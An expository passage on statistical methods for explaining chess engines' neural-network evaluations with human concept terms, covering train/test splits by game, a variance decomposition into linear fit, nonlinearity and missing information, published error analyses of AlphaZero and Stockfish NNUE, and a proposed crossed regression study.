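A test on held-out positions is fair only if the model wasn't trained on nearly identical ones. Removing duplicates doesn't guarantee this, because two positions from the same game can differ by a single pawn move. The usual solution is to put all positions from a game in the same set, either training or test.

McGrath and colleagues split their data by position. They drew 100,000 training positions from 100,000 games, an average of about one per game, so roughly 63 percent of the test positions should come from a game that also supplied a training position. Only around 2.5 percent should be one ply away from a training position, if games have 80 positions. A model with five or six weights also can't memorise individual positions. The split is therefore unlikely to have distorted the value fits. It matters more for their probes, which can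 use 16,384 activations, and it would matter for a regression with a separate term for each piece on each square.

Taking several positions from the same game also makes a sample less informative than the same number of independent positions. If a set has m positions from each game, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as with independent positions. With 20 positions from each of 5,000 games and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 10.5. The 100,000 positions contain about as much information as 9,500 independent ones, and a confidence interval calculated as if they were all independent is about three times too narrow. The variance of the estimated weights increases in a similar way when the terms also change slowly during a game. Self-play sets are especially prone to these problems because researchers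 often generate a few thousand games and take many positions from each.

Splitting the data by game still leaves some openings in both the training and test sets. Ruoss and colleagues took their training games from February 2023 and their test games from March, yet 14.7 percent of the test positions also occurred in the largest training set. They kept these positions because removing them would have made the test set less like real games. For a self-play set whose games start from a list of openings, a stricter test would hold out whole openings, so that the model has to predict the network's evaluation in types of position it hasn't seen.

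## What the unexplained part contains

An R² of 0.50 means that a weighted sum of concept terms leaves half the variance of a network's evaluation unexplained. Some of that half may reflect chess knowledge people lack. But a weighted sum can also leave variance unexplained when the terms contain all the necessary information, because the network combines them in some other way.

### Three parts of the variance

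Let v be the value estimate, c the full list of concept terms for a position, and ℓ the best linear fit. Let m be E[v|c], the average of v over all positions with exactly the same terms. No other function of the terms predicts v with a smaller mean squared error. The variance splits into

Var(v) = Var(ℓ) + Var(m − ℓ) + E[Var(v|c)].

R² is Var(ℓ) divided by Var(v). Var(m − ℓ) measures nonlinearity, the gap between the linear fit ℓ and m, the best possible function of the same terms. E[Var(v|c)] is the variation of v among positions with identical terms, and only this part reflects information the terms miss. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) derive this split in *Models as Approximations, Part I* without assuming that the linear model is true.

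Suppose material is the only term, and the network's evaluation is material plus an attack worth one pawn. The attack favours each side equally often, whatever the material. In one set, 80 percent of the positions have a material difference of ±1 pawn and the rest ±9. In another set, every position has a difference of ±1. The table shows each part as a percentage of the variance, with the illustrative curve from earlier used to convert pawns to expected score.

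| Positions | Scale | Linear fit (R²) | Nonlinearity | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% at ±1, 20% at ±9 | Pawns | 94.4 | 0 | 5.6 |
| | Expected score | 76.5 | 5.7 | 17.8 |
| All at ±1 | Pawns | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| | Expected score | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The attack is worth one pawn in every row, yet its share of the variance runs from 6 to 50 percent. Converting to expected score makes the relation between material and value nonlinear. It also shrinks the differences between won positions, so the attack accounts for more of the variance. In the set with only ±1, the nonlinearity disappears because a straight line can pass through any two points. Buja and colleagues likewise observe that a linear model of real data looks better over a narrow range.

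Whether the terms leave out any information does not depend on the scale. If they fully determine the evaluation in pawns, they also fully determine the expected score.

The split changes slightly for the AlphaZero fit, which uses a tanh. The mean squared error is still the distance between the fit and m plus the missing information, but the explained part no longer equals the variance of the fit. A fit that minimizes absolute error also estimates medians, so some of its distance from m is only the difference between a median and a mean.

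### No random noise to blame

A network gives the same value estimate whenever it receives the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences. Two positions with identical terms and different values must therefore differ in something the network receives and the terms leave out. Buja and colleagues call the variation at identical terms "noise", a word that suits the many regressions whose target is partly random. If the target were the result of a game, for example, even a perfect evaluation would leave a large residual, because the same position can lead to a win one day and a draw the next.

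The unexplained part need not be deep. AlphaZero's input includes the seven preceding positions, castling rights, the number of repetitions and a counter for the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. A side that is a rook up but close to the fifty-move limit may therefore get a value near zero. The terms don't capture this, even though every tournament player knows the rule.

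The unexplained part also contains the network's own mistakes. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero from three random starting points, which suggests comparing the residuals of different runs. Suppose the residuals of two such networks each have a variance of 0.04 over the same positions, and their covariance is 0.03. Three quarters of the residual variance is then common to both networks and can't be an accident of one training run, although both networks could still share a mistake.

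The missing information is hard to measure directly because, in a sample of 100,000 positions, hardly any two will agree on all thirteen of Stockfish's terms. A researcher can estimate it by pairing positions whose terms nearly agree and taking half the average squared difference between their values. A flexible model, such as a large set of decision trees, gives an upper limit, because its error on held-out games is at least as large as the missing information.

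Thirteen finely graded scores can be almost enough to identify a position. If no two positions had the same scores, a function could in theory map each set of scores to the position's exact value, and the missing information would be zero by definition. The journal version by McGrath and colleagues points to a solution, a measure called predictive V-information, which counts only the information that an observer with limited computing ability can extract. For an observer restricted to weighted sums, the amount is proportional to R². A study should therefore state which family of functions it allows, and call information missing only relative to that family.

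### Queens about to disappear

In the best-known inspection of large errors, McGrath and colleagues used a probe to predict Stockfish 8's total score from the activations in the tenth layer of the fully trained AlphaZero network. They then looked at the 0.05 percent of test positions with the largest squared errors, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of these, the prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

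In a typical case, Black might have just taken White's queen, with White about to take back. Stockfish's static score includes Black's temporary lead of a queen. This does little harm in play, because Stockfish searches through the exchange before relying on a static score. AlphaZero's search can stop mid-exchange, so its network has to allow for the recapture. The probe detects this in the network's activations and predicts a score much better for White than Stockfish's.

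In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues hypothesize that the errors come from a difference in what the two engines leave to search. One could test this by replacing Stockfish's static score with the score after a quiescence search. If the hypothesis is right, most of the 12 errors should shrink.

The finding is less anecdotal than a dozen positions might suggest, because it came from the first combination of concept, layer and training stage that the researchers tried, and they did not tune the cutoff. They still expect this case to be exceptional and many other errors to be simple failures of the probe.

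The 12 positions are outliers of the probe. The inspection did not cover the value fit, which predicts AlphaZero's value from Stockfish's terms. The positions would probably have large residuals in that fit too, because the terms would predict a lost game and the network a level one. Even then, the missing concept would be that White can recapture the queen, which beginners learn early.

### Forks, promotions and failed attacks

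In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson searched their 100,000 positions for cases where NNUE and the classical evaluation gave opposite sides a clear advantage, and inspected those cases by hand. NNUE was generally better at assessing threats that take a few moves to carry out.

Pálsson shows four of the positions in his thesis. In one, White is three pawns behind by the textbook count, but a knight check on f6 would attack Black's king and a rook at once. NNUE favours White without any search, but the classical evaluation doesn't. In another, White has two pawns against one, but Black is to move and will promote first, with check. NNUE correctly favours Black.

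The other two positions involve attacks on the king. The classical evaluation prefers the attacker in both, mainly because of its king-safety term, while NNUE slightly and correctly prefers the defender. Pálsson and Björnsson found that the king-safety term often exaggerates the danger when a queen or rook can attack the king immediately.

Some of this skill probably comes from the search scores that Stockfish used as training targets, since the network may have learned to predict what a short search would find.

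These examples show the kind of thing the terms miss, but not how much of the variance it accounts for, and the researchers give no counts. The selection of examples also favours one conclusion about king safety, because Pálsson describes looking for positions where the evaluations disagree and the classical one rests mainly on that term. A search of this kind will find many positions where the king safety term is too large, but it leaves out those where the term is large and both evaluations agree.

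A disagreement with the classical evaluation is also different from a residual. Suppose the classical evaluation gives White three pawns for king safety and nothing else, and NNUE gives −0.3. They disagree by 3.3 pawns. If the surrogate regression gives king safety a weight of 0.25, it predicts 0.75, and the residual is only −1.05 because the low weight removes most of the exaggeration. The forks are more likely to stay in the residual, since reweighting the old terms can't reveal a knight move that hasn't been played yet.

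Newer networks may behave differently. Stockfish 18 added inputs that directly encode which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 removed the redundant ones and added features for pairs of pawns. Both changes made it easier for the network to use relations between pieces that the 14.1 network had to compute from their squares.

### A different method or a poor label

Pálsson and Björnsson attribute the low weight of king safety to NNUE having learned a more effective way to evaluate it. They argue that the network must understand the concept because it assesses attacks well.

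A simpler explanation is that the old term is a poor label. A grandmaster also gives little weight to a harmless queen check. If the formula is wrong in such positions, any good judge, human or network, will disagree with it, and a low weight reflects the formula's error rather than NNUE's method. McGrath and colleagues raise the same difficulty for complex concepts such as threats, where a poor match can mean that the network doesn't compute the components, or only that it weights them differently.

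Evidence from inside the network doesn't settle the matter. Probes predict king safety poorly from NNUE's first layer, but Pálsson and Björnsson found in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* that probe accuracy is a somewhat unreliable guide to a concept's importance. They trained versions of the network without the positions that contain a given concept, such as those where only one side has the bishop pair, and measured how much playing strength fell. Pálsson's thesis reports that, across only six concepts, this loss had a correlation of 0.69 with the accuracy of a linear probe and 0.73 with that of a small neural network probe. The method is also hard to apply to king safety, because nobody can remove every position where a king is in some degree of danger.

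Some evidence suggests that the old formulas are useful labels. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela's network solves in a middle layer but gets wrong in its final output. Using concepts such as king safety and threats, they found that the late layers favour safer play, and they recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions by steering the network against that preference. However, this finding concerns Leela's choice of moves. In 97 percent of those puzzles, Leela's value head rated the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen one, so a preference that affects its moves need not affect its evaluations.

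Three regressions could separate the explanations for NNUE:

1. Allow a curve for the old king-safety term. If danger scores only need flattening at the high end, the term has the right information on the wrong scale.
2. Replace the term with its ingredients, each with its own weight. If the fit improves a lot, NNUE and the programmers look at the same things and weigh them differently.
3. Replace it with another human measure, such as grandmasters' ratings of how safe each king is. If these ratings predict NNUE's evaluation well, the network agrees with people and the old formula was at fault.

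If all three failed, the case for a different method would be much stronger. For now, the poor-label explanation fits the published positions at least as well, because people can see why those attacks fail.

### A crossed analysis

Published fits differ in so many ways at once that nobody can trace a low R² to its cause. A better study would use the same network and terms throughout, and vary everything else in every combination. Stockfish 14.1 is convenient for this because it contains both NNUE and the thirteen terms. Later versions of Stockfish removed the terms.

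1. Collect human games and self-play games, and take the same number of positions from each game. Assign whole games to training or testing.
2. Fit the terms to NNUE's evaluation in pawns with a plain weighted sum, and to its expected score with a link function. Do each with squared and with absolute error. Two scales, two losses and two position sets make eight fits.
3. Test every fit on held-out games of both kinds, which gives 16 results. Report the size of the typical error next to R².
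4. Train a flexible model on the same terms for each scale and position set, to estimate how much of the error is nonlinearity.
5. Divide each fit's R² by several credit rules, for example each term's fit alone, its last-in gain and its Shapley share.
6. Draw games at random with replacement, repeat the fits, and do this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results gives the uncertainty.

Resampling matters even though the network is deterministic, because when the true relation is curved, a new sample of positions gives a different best-fitting line. The usual standard error treats this curvature as random noise of equal size everywhere. Buja and colleagues compared the usual standard error with one from resampling in data on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. The resampling standard error was between 0.6 and 1.8 times as large, depending on the term. With it, one effect's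 t statistic fell from 2.8 to 1.6, so the effect no longer looked significant.

Their method resamples single observations, which assumes that the observations are independent. Positions from the same game are not independent, so whole games have to be resampled here. The games should be split into training and test sets before resampling, or copies of the same game could land in both. Using the same draw of games for fits that share a position set also gives an interval for the difference between two scales or losses, which is usually more informative than two separate intervals.

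### Missing concepts or measurement

The results would point to different causes.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The flexible model removes most of the remaining error | The terms contain the information, but a weighted sum has the wrong shape |
| The unexplained share is large in pawns and small in expected score | Differences between positions that are already won |
| R² differs between human and self-play positions, but the weights and typical errors agree | The spread of the terms |
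| Credit moves between terms from rule to rule | Overlapping terms |
| A large error remains for every model, on both scales and in both position sets | Missing information |

Weights that work on human positions but fail on self-play positions need careful interpretation. Buja and colleagues show that if the average value at given terms is the same function in both sets, the linear weights can differ only when that function is curved. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the argument to other kinds of regression, so a tanh fit avoids this problem only if tanh is the right curve. The function can also differ between the two sets. If attacks tend to accompany a material deficit in self-play games but not in human ones, the same material score corresponds to different average values in each set.

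The flexible model can help to tell a missing concept from curvature. If the weighted sum transfers badly but the flexible model transfers well, the cause is curvature. If the flexible model also transfers badly in the range of scores that both sets cover, a missing concept is the better explanation.

Missing information counts as knowledge only if it is correct and remains after concepts that people already have are added to the fit. If it is correct, then among positions with the same predicted value, those with higher residuals should do better in a deep search or in actual games. Otherwise the residual may consist of the network's errors. McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 existing human concepts for their probes, including forks and pins, but left them out of the value fit. Adding them, along with the fifty-move counter and a count of pending captures, would probably remove many of the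 errors that inspection has found so far.

Whatever remained would be a candidate for knowledge that people lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* defines this as machine knowledge minus human knowledge, or M − H, and warns that studying a machine through human concepts can reveal only what the two share. A residual has the same limitation. It can show where the human terms fail, but someone still has to work out what those positions have in common. The factors that McGrath and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero's later layers without human labels might be a place to look, since most remain unexplained.
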